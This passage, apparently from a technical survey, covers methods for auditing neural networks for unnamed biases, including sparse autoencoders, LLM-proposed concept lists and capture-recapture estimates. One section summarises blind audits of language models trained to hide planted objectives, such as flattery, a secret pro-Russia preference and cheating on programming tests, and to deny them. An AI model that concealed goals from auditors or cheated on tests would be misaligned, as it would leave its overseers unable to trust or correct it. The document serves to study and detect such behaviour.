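Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some large tests, two of which Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that a classifier using autoencoder features did not beat one using the original activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After such results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

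Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start with a concept someone has already named. An autoencoder's version of the activations can't contain more information than the original, so it can do little to improve a classifier for a known concept. They argue that autoencoders are useful for finding concepts nobody has named in advance, such as the features of a headline that predict clicks. In that task, the autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives.

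An auditor looking for an unlisted bias is in this second position. Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature is less of a problem here, because the researcher can label the data for the proposed concept and test it directly. That test catches wrong proposals, but it can't reveal a bias for which the autoencoder yielded no proposal.

### Blind audits of language models

Blind audits test whether such tools help an auditor who doesn't know the answer. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent working alone succeeded at the same task 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic calls interpretability tools and a search of the training data key to success, but it had also used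 this task to develop the agents.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested many more models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

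Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one kind of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, because features about regulation prompted it to ask the right questions. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

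In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. By design, some models explained their rule correctly, some gave a false explanation and some gave none. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted others.

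| Help given to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, estimates how much each fact contributed to the output. The autoencoder's features distinguished facts in the rule from other facts no better than chance. The auditor needed to know which facts the model used, but the features only showed which facts were in the input. Every relevant fact had an ordinary name and appeared in the input, so a lack of vocabulary does not explain the failure.

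*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary with how researchers train the behaviour in, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to natural behaviours. Anthropic reports a test in which predictors judged whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors with tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder, did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

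### Where the gaps return

Extracting concepts from activations removes the need for labels, but the inputs may still lack examples of a relevant concept. The autoencoder tool in AuditBench read activations from 50 general prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped to find it. The general prompts may never have activated the relevant features.

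The method can also miss a pattern that is present in the data. In the coloured digits, the digit nine was grey, and Vitry and colleagues found no bias pattern for it in any run. They suspect that the network treated grey as the default and hardly encoded it. In CelebA, gender was instead spread over patterns for lips, eye make-up and hair, none of which matched it closely. Asking for more patterns doesn't necessarily help, since the factorisation may then divide one cue among several.

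The loss function of a sparse autoencoder makes rare and faint features easy to lose. Suppose a feature adds a component of length $m$ to the activations in a share $p$ of the images, at right angles to everything else. Leaving it out costs $m^2$ in each of those images. Coding it with strength $z$ along a direction of length 1 costs $(m-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = m - \lambda/2$. The average saving from including the feature is therefore

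$$p\left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

as long as $m$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Below that, the autoencoder does best to ignore the feature. With $\lambda = 1$, a bone texture of length 4 in half of the X-rays saves 6.1, while a tag of length 2 in 1% of them saves 0.02. If the dictionary has room for only one of the two, training will favour the texture. The tag may nevertheless decide the diagnosis, because the later layers can amplify a small component. A low reconstruction error, like a high completeness score, is compatible with a serious rare bias.

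### When the pattern has no good name

Even if the search finds the tag, somebody still has to name the pattern, and the correlation-explanation problem can return there. In the engineer's data, 80% of tagged X-rays show a bone spur. If she gives a language model ten whole X-rays on which the feature is strong, about eight will show a spur, and the model may answer "bone spur" because it is a more familiar answer than "hospital tag". Checking that name on new X-rays would show 80% agreement, which looks good unless somebody also tests "hospital tag" and sees that it matches better.

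The automatic names in the gradient-trail study were sometimes close but wrong. For patches of open water, an image classifier gave "wave" and "sea" but also "gray whale" and "harbor seal". For the blond class, it gave "human hair" and "hair wig", but the researchers thought from the patches that the pattern concerned the hair's length and shape. An auditor who read only the names could have concluded that the network was correctly using hair colour.

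A disagreement about whether existing words are enough to describe these concepts lies behind these errors. Peng and colleagues define a concept by its description in natural language, and call it "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if she understands it well once she sees it. Hospital tags and eyeliner fit that definition, but the trace of race in X-rays may not, and neither may the changes that Lang and colleagues' experts could see but not describe. A method that outputs a phrase will give the nearest phrase for such patterns, however well it found them.

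An auditor can still act on a pattern before anybody has named it. Vitry and colleagues flagged a pattern of dark hair in CelebA and could not say which aspect of it carried the bias, yet removing the flagged patterns together raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 10.4 points. The engineer could likewise remove an unnamed pattern, see which diagnoses change, and show those X-rays to a radiologist. Without a description of the pattern, though, she could not judge whether it is a legitimate sign of disease.

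## Lists of candidate concepts written by language models

An auditor can start with a list of named concepts instead of finding patterns in a model's activations and then naming them. The engineer with the knee X-rays could ask a language model for several hundred things that might mislead an arthritis classifier, then test each one on her network. She would no longer depend on a database that other people had labelled for their own purposes. Since 2023, several teams have automated this approach for image classifiers, image generators and language models. Some call it open-set bias detection because nobody fixes the list in advance.

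### Proposing, testing and allowing for luck

Candidate concepts can come from a language model that reads samples of the task and suggests them, or from a captioning model's descriptions of the training images. The auditor then needs examples with and without each concept, which she can find in existing data, generate, or make by editing. She compares the audited model's outputs on the two sets and adjusts the results for the number of concepts she has tested.

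That last step matters because testing a long list produces false findings by chance. Suppose the model uses none of 1,000 candidate concepts. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags one unused concept in 20, so about 50 of them will look like biases. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of candidates, so each must pass at 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%.

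A stricter level makes real effects harder to detect. If the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, the number of examples she needs is roughly proportional to

$$(z + 0.84)^2$$

where $z$ is the number of standard errors a result must reach to pass. It is 1.96 for a single candidate and 4.06 for 1,000, so the long list needs about three times as many examples. This is affordable if a program can generate them. But the correction deals only with luck. A candidate that correlates with the model's real cue can pass at any level, however strict.

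### BEE, which compares a classifier's weights with phrases

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) proposes BEE, a method that needs no examples until the final check. It uses an embedding model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in one space. The classifier is a linear layer on top, with one weight vector per class in that same space. Each vector starts as the embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck". Training on the dataset then moves it towards whatever helps to predict the class, including things that merely appear alongside the class.

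For images, the candidates come from captions of the training pictures. A program extracts phrases, and a language model and a dictionary remove words that refer to the classes, so that "bird sitting on a boat" becomes "boat". With $w_k$ for the trained weights of class $k$ and $M(c)$ for the embedding of candidate $c$, the score is

$$s_{k,c} = w_k^\top M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top M(c)$$

Subtracting the smallest similarity removes candidates that resemble every class equally. This is a weak filter when there are many classes, since a phrase that resembles 999 of 1,000 classes still scores highly for all 999. BEE then sorts the scores and keeps those before the sharpest bend in the resulting curve. This cut-off doesn't take into account how easily a score could arise by chance.

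| Dataset | Candidates | Phrases kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 294 | 43 | "forest floor" for land birds, "lifeguard" for water birds |
| CelebA | 280 | 20 | "man", "hat" and "dark" for hair that is not blond |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 587 | 49 | "troll" for offensive, "policy" for non-offensive |

The results include the known cues, background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. Păduraru and colleagues count many other phrases as new because competing methods had not returned them. However, nearly all of the 43 phrases for Waterbirds describe either land or water, so they amount to far fewer than 43 biases. Some of the other phrases may not be biases. "Troll" is a reasonable sign of an offensive comment, and "dark" could be what remained of "dark hair" after the filter removed "hair".

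BEE's main advantage is that it doesn't need the classifier to make mistakes. To test this, the researchers removed every training example that contradicted the bias, such as water birds on land, then retrained the classifier with a penalty that kept all classes equally close to each phrase BEE had flagged. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random phrases from the filtered list. On CivilComments, it rose from 18.6% to 31.3%, compared with 19.1% for random phrases. On CelebA, it barely changed (from 9.6% to 10.4%). The method of Vitry and colleagues, which learns from errors, would have had few errors to learn from in such data.

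The researchers also trained a classifier to identify chest examination reports with no abnormal findings. BEE linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to "no finding". Adding "chest examination" to every report, which doesn't change any diagnosis, lowered the share of abnormal reports that the classifier recognised by 2.2%. The effect is small, but the test intervenes directly on the text, and the errors it causes are missed diseases.

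### Where the figure of 95% comes from

For ImageNet, BEE had 368,170 candidates, so even a test at the 0.1% significance level would pass about 368 useless ones for each class. Păduraru and colleagues checked three highly ranked phrases by generating 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the suspected cue. They confirmed by hand that the pictures matched the prompts.

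| Animal and added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Wrongly put in the linked class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

According to the paper's abstract, BEE found concepts that "slash the ImageNet accuracy by up to 95%". This figure refers to the first row, where accuracy for one class fell by 94.7 percentage points on generated pictures, not to accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

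The last column is better evidence than the fall in accuracy. Adding people to a picture makes the bird less prominent, which could lower any classifier's accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why nearly every error was "fire truck". A comparison with an unrelated addition, such as nurses, would show how much of the fall was due to clutter. With a different image generator, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on 20 pictures of each kind, and every error was "fire truck".

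Other classifiers trained on ImageNet varied widely in accuracy on the same pictures of peafowl with firemen. AlexNet, an early network, got 4.6% right. A ResNet50 got 30.1% with one published set of weights and 80.1% with another, and some of the largest models exceeded 99%. The association is therefore widespread, but its strength depends heavily on how the network was trained.

BEE's score can also reflect what the embedding model knew before training. With $w_k^0$ for the starting weights, the similarity splits into two parts:

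$$w_k^\top M(c) = (w_k^0)^\top M(c) + (w_k - w_k^0)^\top M(c)$$

The first part is the similarity between the class name and the candidate, and only the second part comes from training on the dataset. "Fire truck" and "firemen" have related meanings, so the pair could rank highly even if training had not changed the weights. Reporting the second part separately would help show what training contributed.

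Even a score based on the second part could rank the wrong concept first. If training moved the weights towards a cue that no caption mentioned, the top phrase would be whichever candidate lay closest to that cue in the embedding space. This is the same correlation-explanation problem, except that the concepts are linked by similar meaning or appearance rather than by co-occurrence in a labelled database. In BEE's ranking for "crossword", for example, "crochet squares" scores 0.283 and "man reading a newspaper" 0.290. Crocheted squares look like a grid and might mislead the classifier, but confirming this would require a test on images.

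Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models omit details and that low-level cues can disappear in the embedding. A captioning model trained on everyday photographs might describe all of the engineer's images as an X-ray of a knee, and then "hospital tag" would never become a candidate.

### Image generators and the details a prompt leaves open

An image generator has to fill in whatever its prompt doesn't specify. If a prompt asks for a nurse without specifying the nurse's sex, a generator that draws only women is biased, even though no single picture is wrong. *OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) looks for such patterns without a fixed list of biases. A language model reads a set of captions and writes possible biases for each, with the categories to count and a question that tells them apart (described in the survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). For the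 nurse, it might propose "gender", the categories "male" and "female", and a question about the nurse's gender. The generator then makes several pictures from the caption, and a model that answers questions about images sorts them into the categories.

D'Incà and colleagues tested three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and report biases that nobody had investigated before. They also report agreement with human judgement and with methods that use predefined biases. The comparison with those methods is possible only for biases that both kinds of method cover, so it supports the measurements but provides little evidence about which biases the language model failed to propose. *TIBET* (2023) uses a similar procedure but compares pictures from the original prompt with pictures from altered prompts. GPT-3 generates both the list of possible biases and the altered prompts.

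Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, avoid naming a bias before measuring it. For one prompt, they generate $N$ pictures and have a language model write $N$ more specific versions of the prompt, such as a male nurse or a nurse outdoors. CLIP supplies the similarity between each text and each picture. Let $t_i$ be the similarity of text $i$ to its closest picture, $p_j$ that of picture $j$ to its closest text, and $\bar{S}$ the average over all pairs. The score is

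$$\text{bias} = \frac{Q_\alpha(t) + Q_\alpha(p)}{2\,\bar{S}}$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is a low percentile. The first term is small if some of the texts have no matching picture, for example when the generator never draws a man. The second is small if some pictures match none of the texts. A lower score therefore means more bias. A search procedure keeps the prompts with the lowest scores, has the language model vary them, and repeats, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the prompts either.

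On portraits of people in different professions, the score's ranking correlated at 0.72 with official employment statistics, compared with 0.68 for an earlier method designed for social biases. That test concerns gender and race, which auditors already check for. But the second term could also expose a concept missing from the language model's list. In the nurse example, the written variations covered gender, race, style and surroundings, but not the face masks that one generator often added. A person who looked at the pictures would notice the masks and could add the missing word, provided that CLIP's similarities had flagged that prompt.

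*AutoDebias* (2025) reports 98.7% accuracy for general biases in its best setting, but it tested the method on images that annotators had selected because they showed the target biases. The figure therefore measures how well the method recognises biases people had already identified.

### Biases that a model's reasoning does not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it may miss some of their biases. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that in most cases bias in the reasoning had a correlation of less than 0.6 with bias in the output. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore search for what they call unverbalised biases, concepts that shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning does not cite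 as a justification.

They tested seven models from 2025 on choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students. For each task, a language model read 30 of the inputs and proposed concepts, without seeing the audited models' answers. Another language model then edited each application into two versions, one with the concept and one without, and a third judged whether the edits had changed anything else.

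The statistical test uses only pairs in which the decision changed. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the version with the concept, and $n_-$ the number in which it accepted only the other. McNemar's test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-}$$

If 1,000 pairs gave 60 changes in favour of the concept and 20 against it, the acceptance rate would differ by 4 percentage points and the statistic would be 20. A concept with no effect would produce a result at least that large about 8 times in a million, so the finding would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 90 candidates (0.05 / 90, or about 0.0006). The researchers discarded a concept if the model cited it in more than 30% of the responses examined.

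| | Hiring | Loans | Admissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts proposed | 260 | 256 | 131 | 647 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 257 | 191 | 108 | 556 |
| Left after checking the edits | 90 | 152 | 79 | 321 |
| Unverbalised biases, all seven models | 23 | 18 | 11 | 52 |

The last row counts a concept once for every model that showed the bias, and several concepts signal the same thing in different ways, such as by a pronoun or a first name. Of the 52 findings, 46 concern gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favour women or minorities. The 647 proposals led to three concepts that earlier manual studies had not covered, which account for the other six findings: fluency in Spanish (one model), proficiency in English (three) and a formal tone (two).

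The shifts were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, but the decision on an individual application can reverse. In one loan application, a janitor stated an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application when it described him as Caucasian, and its reasoning mentioned possible fraud. The model approved the loan when the application described him as African American, and its reasoning described the same income as strong.

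Few of the 52 findings are likely to be due to chance. Seven models and three tasks make 21 audits, each with at most a 5% chance of containing a false finding, so we would expect false findings in about one audit at most. Arcuschin and colleagues report that a third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict this. This is probably because they calculated the intervals as if the two versions of an application were separate samples rather than a pair, which makes the intervals wider than necessary.

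A single audit that finds nothing is less reliable. When the researchers repeated the loan audit five times on one model, they found a gender bias every time, English proficiency and formal tone four times, and ethnicity only twice. The filter for stated reasons also hides some large effects. In hiring, English proficiency changed one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but 79% of the model's responses mentioned it, so it isn't among the 52. An auditor who wants to know everything a model relies on would need to keep these results too.

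The finding about Spanish shows that a generated concept can also be a proxy for another. To check whether models reward languages in general, the researchers repeated the hiring test with four languages, four models and 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. The researchers infer that the Spanish effect probably has an ethnic or cultural component. The evidence is tentative, because none of these effects remained significant after the full correction and the model with the original bias was not among the four. Still, an auditor who stopped at "Spanish fluency" might have mistaken the bias for a preference for useful skills.

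### How open the list is

To measure how many biases their method misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or penalise certain concepts. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases, or 85%. However, the 20 concepts they planted came from the method's own list of candidates, so the experiment measures only how often the method detects a bias once its concept is on the list. If the list included half the cues a model uses, the method would find about 43% of all the cues at that detection rate.

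The wording of the request affects which concepts a language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues asked theirs what might sway a "malicious or biased human" and drew its attention to protected attributes such as race. This is a sensible way to find human prejudices, and it probably explains why most of the confirmed biases were familiar ones. It is less suited to finding cues that no person would use, such as the fork that made Casper and colleagues' network answer "cicada". Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that biases the language model does not suggest will go untested, and they recommend adding suggestions from experts.

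In the engineer's case, a language model would probably suggest the hospital tag, because published papers describe networks that relied on such marks. It could therefore help when only the label is missing. If the probe dataset has no tagged X-rays, editing or generating images could supply them. But both steps require someone or something to describe the concept in words. If the network used a trace of the scanner that nobody can describe, the engineer could not ask for two versions of an X-ray that differ only in that trace.

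The proposer may also share blind spots with the model under audit. Two language models trained on similar text may both treat a formal tone as ordinary evidence of reliability, so that the audited model uses it and the proposer leaves it off the list. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, models from OpenAI proposed the concepts, edited the applications, checked the edits and judged the reasoning, and one of the audited models was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their list did include a formal tone, so this blind spot did not occur, but their experiments don't measure how common others are.

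Using a second proposer from a different company would help, but agreement between the two could be misleading. Suppose a model uses 100 features, and each proposer independently lists 80% of the 50 that are easy to think of and none of the rest. Each list then has 40 real features, 32 of which are on both. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap, which here gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. An auditor using this method would conclude that the combined list of 48 features was 96% complete, although it would contain fewer than half of the features the model uses.

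## How to design an audit whose list is known to be incomplete

Two concept lists can agree and still share a gap, so an auditor can't know that her list is complete. She has to assume that something is missing, and this affects the order of her work, how she checks her methods and what she can claim at the end. She can still use a fixed concept set, which does several things better than an open-ended search.

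### The case for a fixed concept set

A fixed concept set can be used to test for a bias that someone already suspects. If the hospital wants to know whether the knee network relies on the tag, the engineer can label the tag, test it and report the result. TCAV may also raise fewer false alarms than heatmaps when used this way, though the evidence for that was weak. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected concept against the output class that it accompanied in training. A tag that accompanied severe arthritis might have an unremarkable score for a moderate grade, so an engineer who doesn't know which class the tag accompanied should test every class.

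A second auditor who uses the same list of concepts, the same images and the same code should get nearly the same report. Open-ended searches are less stable. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan audit five times on one model, it found the ethnicity bias only twice. A fixed list also allows fair comparisons, which is why Bau and colleagues used one list for all their networks. A hospital choosing between three knee networks needs to run the same tests on each.

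An auditor can also commit to a probe dataset and a set of concepts before she sees any results. This prevents a developer from running the audit on several datasets and publishing only the most favourable report. If each of five datasets has an independent 80% chance of revealing a real bias, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the developer could publish the report from that dataset.

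*The geometry of AI validation* (2026) shows how to do this in a different kind of audit, which predicts how well a system performs when it generates 100 answers to a coding task and keeps the highest-scoring one. The researchers randomly split the tasks into 82 for discovery and 82 held out. They used the first group to choose among three audit rules, then froze the choice before calculating any errors on the second.

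Sinha and Zhang describe a trade-off between labelled and unlabelled concepts. People have more control over models trained on labelled concepts and trust them more, but labelling is expensive. Unlabelled concepts avoid that expense, but people then have to work out what they mean. The extra trust is justified only for the concepts on the list.

### Testing a suspicion and searching for one

An audit therefore has two tasks, which need different methods and different standards of evidence.

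| | Testing a named suspicion | Searching for unnamed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the network use the hospital tag? | What else does the network use? |
| Suitable methods | Concept vectors, edited images, matched pairs | Reviewing errors, factorisation, sparse autoencoders, feature synthesis, language-model proposals |
| Requirements | Labelled examples or convincing edits | Varied images and people to examine the results |
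| Cost of a false finding | A needless repair or a rejected network | One more test |
| Meaning of an empty result | No effect large enough for the test to detect | No leads from these methods |

Because a false lead does little harm, the engineer can search with a loose threshold and then test strictly. If the search produces 50 leads, a Bonferroni correction requires each to pass at the 0.001 level, compared with 0.00005 for an unsorted list of 1,000 candidates. She should test the leads on X-rays that she did not use in the search, because a lead that stood out by chance will stand out again in the same images but probably not in new ones.

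Some audits search for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly without first identifying the feature responsible. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes such a search. After each batch of results, the auditor retrains a second model to predict where the audited system will perform badly, then uses its predictions to choose the next inputs. Choosing inputs based on earlier results would invalidate an ordinary significance test, so the paper provides statistics that remain valid.

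This gives auditors a way to find failures that nobody listed, provided they have suitable inputs. If a system is new and no data exist from its intended use, the auditor has to write or generate the inputs. According to the paper, success then depends heavily on what she or her generator can produce. A failure found this way is real, but it may affect a smaller share of actual users than the auditor set out to detect. The engineer would also still have to find out what the badly classified X-rays have in common.

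### The order of work

The engineer first lists every concept the audit can report, who labelled it, and how many probe images contain it, since a concept with ten examples gets a much weaker test than one with a thousand. She also names the kinds of feature that the list leaves out, such as position in the image, the make of the scanner and brightness. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly ask developers of explanation methods to publish each new method with an analysis of how the probe dataset affects its results, how learnable its concepts are and how many concepts people can use.

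Next she chooses the probe images. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise matching them to the training data, but they also conclude that an explanation applies only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. The hospital wants to know how the network will behave on its own patients, so the probe images should represent them too. Auditing a different population can mislead, as Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025) show in *P2NIA*. They audited a model trained on Californian data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among Californians, the share of positive predictions differed by only 0.01 between men and women. An auditor who used people from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah would have reached the wrong conclusion about the same model.

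The engineer can resolve this by testing the network on three sets of images and reporting each result separately, since pooling them would hide a bias that appears in only one set. The first set comes from the hospital that supplied the training data, where the network could have learned its shortcuts. The second comes from the hospital that will use the network. The third, which may be small, contains X-rays that break the usual correlations, such as tagged knees without bone spurs.

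She then runs the concept audit and reports the residual, the best score the method could have achieved, and the margin of error. She keeps the images on which the concepts fail to reproduce the network's output, because they are a good place to start the later search. The report for the hospital should show no more than about 32 concepts, but the full results can go in an appendix.

Before the auditor blames any concept, she intervenes on it. If the regression points to bone spurs, she adds and removes spurs in a sample of X-rays and measures the change in the network's output. As a control, she makes unrelated edits of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches. If a generative model makes the edits, she checks that it hasn't also changed the tag. If editing the spurs has no effect, they are probably correlated with something else that affects the output, and the X-rays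 that led to the false finding may show what it is.

Next, at least two people should search for biases without the list, working separately and using different kinds of method. For example, one could factorise the activations while the other reviews misclassified X-rays with a radiologist. They should not share their findings until both have finished, because the overlap between independent searches helps to estimate how many biases both missed.

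When a search finds the tag, the engineer labels it and runs the concept audit again. In the worked example, the coefficient for bone spurs was 0.6 when the tag was missing from the list. With both features included, it falls to 0 and the coefficient for the tag is 1. She should recheck every earlier finding, since adding a concept can change the results for all the others. She should also give the longer list a new version number. If an older network passed version 1 and a newer one fails version 2, the results may differ because the list changed.

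No round of auditing can prove that the list is complete. Auditors can reasonably stop when a full round finds nothing new and the same methods have recently found biases planted in a copy of the network. If time or money runs out first, the report should give that as the reason for stopping.

Finally, she tests the network on data she did not use in the earlier steps and compares error rates between hospitals, scanners and groups of patients. This comparison can reveal the effect of a feature that nobody has named. The test conditions should match real use as closely as possible. In *The geometry of AI validation*, one system's average results when it chose among up to 8 answers were compatible with a result anywhere from 0.186 to 0.992 when it chose among 100. Measuring up to 20 answers narrowed the range to 0.690–0.737, but allowing for sampling error widened it to 0.102–0.999. The ends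 of these ranges are constructed extremes, and the paper does not estimate how often they occur, but they show that an audit can fit its own data perfectly and still leave behaviour under other conditions almost unknown.

### How many planted biases an audit should find

To measure how often her methods miss a bias, the engineer can ask a colleague to plant biases in some copies of the network and leave other copies unaltered. The colleague should not tell her what the biases are or which copies contain them.

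If the methods miss a share $p$ of all such biases, the chance that they find $n$ out of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 planted biases, all found, the bound is 0.139. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 14%.

| Biases planted, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
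|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the methods miss 2 of 20, the measured miss rate is 10% and the upper bound is 28%.

The bound applies only to biases of the kind she planted. TCAV found planted tags but missed planted blur, so a perfect score on 20 tags would be no evidence about blur. If she plants 10 tags and 10 blurred backgrounds and finds them all, the bound for each kind is 26%. The planted biases must also differ. Planting the same tag in 20 copies of the network tests whether the methods find that tag reliably, but it counts as only one example of a tag.

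Software engineers have also planted artificial faults in a program to estimate how many real ones it contains. Mills proposed the method in 1972, as Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) recount in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. The estimate depends on real and planted faults being equally easy to find. Musa and colleagues objected that planted faults are much easier to find, and Casper and colleagues made the same point about trojans in neural networks. The engineer should therefore plant weak biases as well as strong ones and report a separate miss rate for each.

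The miss rate also differs from the chance that a network with a clean report is biased. Suppose 30% of knee networks rely on a tag, and the audit misses 14% of those but never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 networks, 42 biased ones and all 700 unbiased ones would receive a clean report, so about 6% of those with clean reports would rely on a tag. This result depends on the assumed 30%, and nobody knows the true share for real networks.

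### Estimating the unseen from the overlap

Planting biases in a network tests how well an audit finds biases that the experimenters thought of. Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of a population from two overlapping samples, uses the biases already in the network. If two searches find mostly the same biases, this suggests that they missed few.

Suppose one search finds 12 biases, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second search found 6 of the first one's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 findings are half of the total, there are 20 biases. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the two counts and $m$ for the overlap, the estimate is

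$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the searches found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different biases, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen. A version of the formula for small samples, given in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives an estimated total of about 19 biases.

The same paper lists reliable matching among the method's conditions, which would be difficult in a bias audit. One search may report a "hospital tag" and the other "letters in the corner". If the engineer doesn't notice that these are the same thing, the overlap drops from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises from 20 to 24.

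#### Experience with software inspections

Programmers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether a document needs another inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several people read the document separately and list its faults, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total. Most of the research that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed evaluated the estimates, and they called for more experience of using them in practice. ISENSE, a later tool described in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), predicts how many bugs a program contains from the overlap between samples of crowdworkers' reports.

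Briand and colleagues tested the method on documents whose faults were known. Professionals at NASA had inspected requirements for satellite ground software, a cash machine and a parking garage, and the researchers used their data to calculate an estimate for every possible group of inspectors. The estimates were typically too low. No formula was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, the best had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or more, formulas that allowed for some faults being easier to find than others had median errors of 5–16%.

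Even then, a single estimate could be far off. A follow-up, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998), points out that occasional extreme errors make even a usually accurate formula hard to trust. The estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* reports that, for requirements documents from a student project, they were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

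An auditor with only two searches should therefore treat a figure of 20 as very rough. The NASA results suggest using at least four, though nobody knows whether four is right for neural networks.

#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a bias found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, an obvious bias is easy for both searches to find. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical example, in which death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cases of cancer, so they overlap more than they would by chance.

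The effect can be large. Suppose the knee network has 40 biases, 10 conspicuous and 30 faint. The two searches are independent within each group, but both find conspicuous biases more easily. The table gives the average number found.

| | Number present | First search | Second search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Faint | 30 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6.0 |

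The totals are the same as before, so the formula again estimates 20 biases, but 24 are unseen instead of 4. The engineer would think she had found 80% of the biases when she had found 40%. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* warns of the same error in disease records, where lists that tend to contain the same patients make reporting look more complete than it is.

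Sun and colleagues express the dependence as an odds ratio. This is the odds that the second search finds a bias the first one found, divided by the odds that it finds a bias the first one missed. With $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for the biases that only one search found, and $n_{11}$ for those that both found,

$$\text{unseen} = \text{OR} \times \frac{n_{10}\,n_{01}}{n_{11}} = \text{OR} \times \frac{6 \times 4}{6} = 4 \times \text{OR}$$

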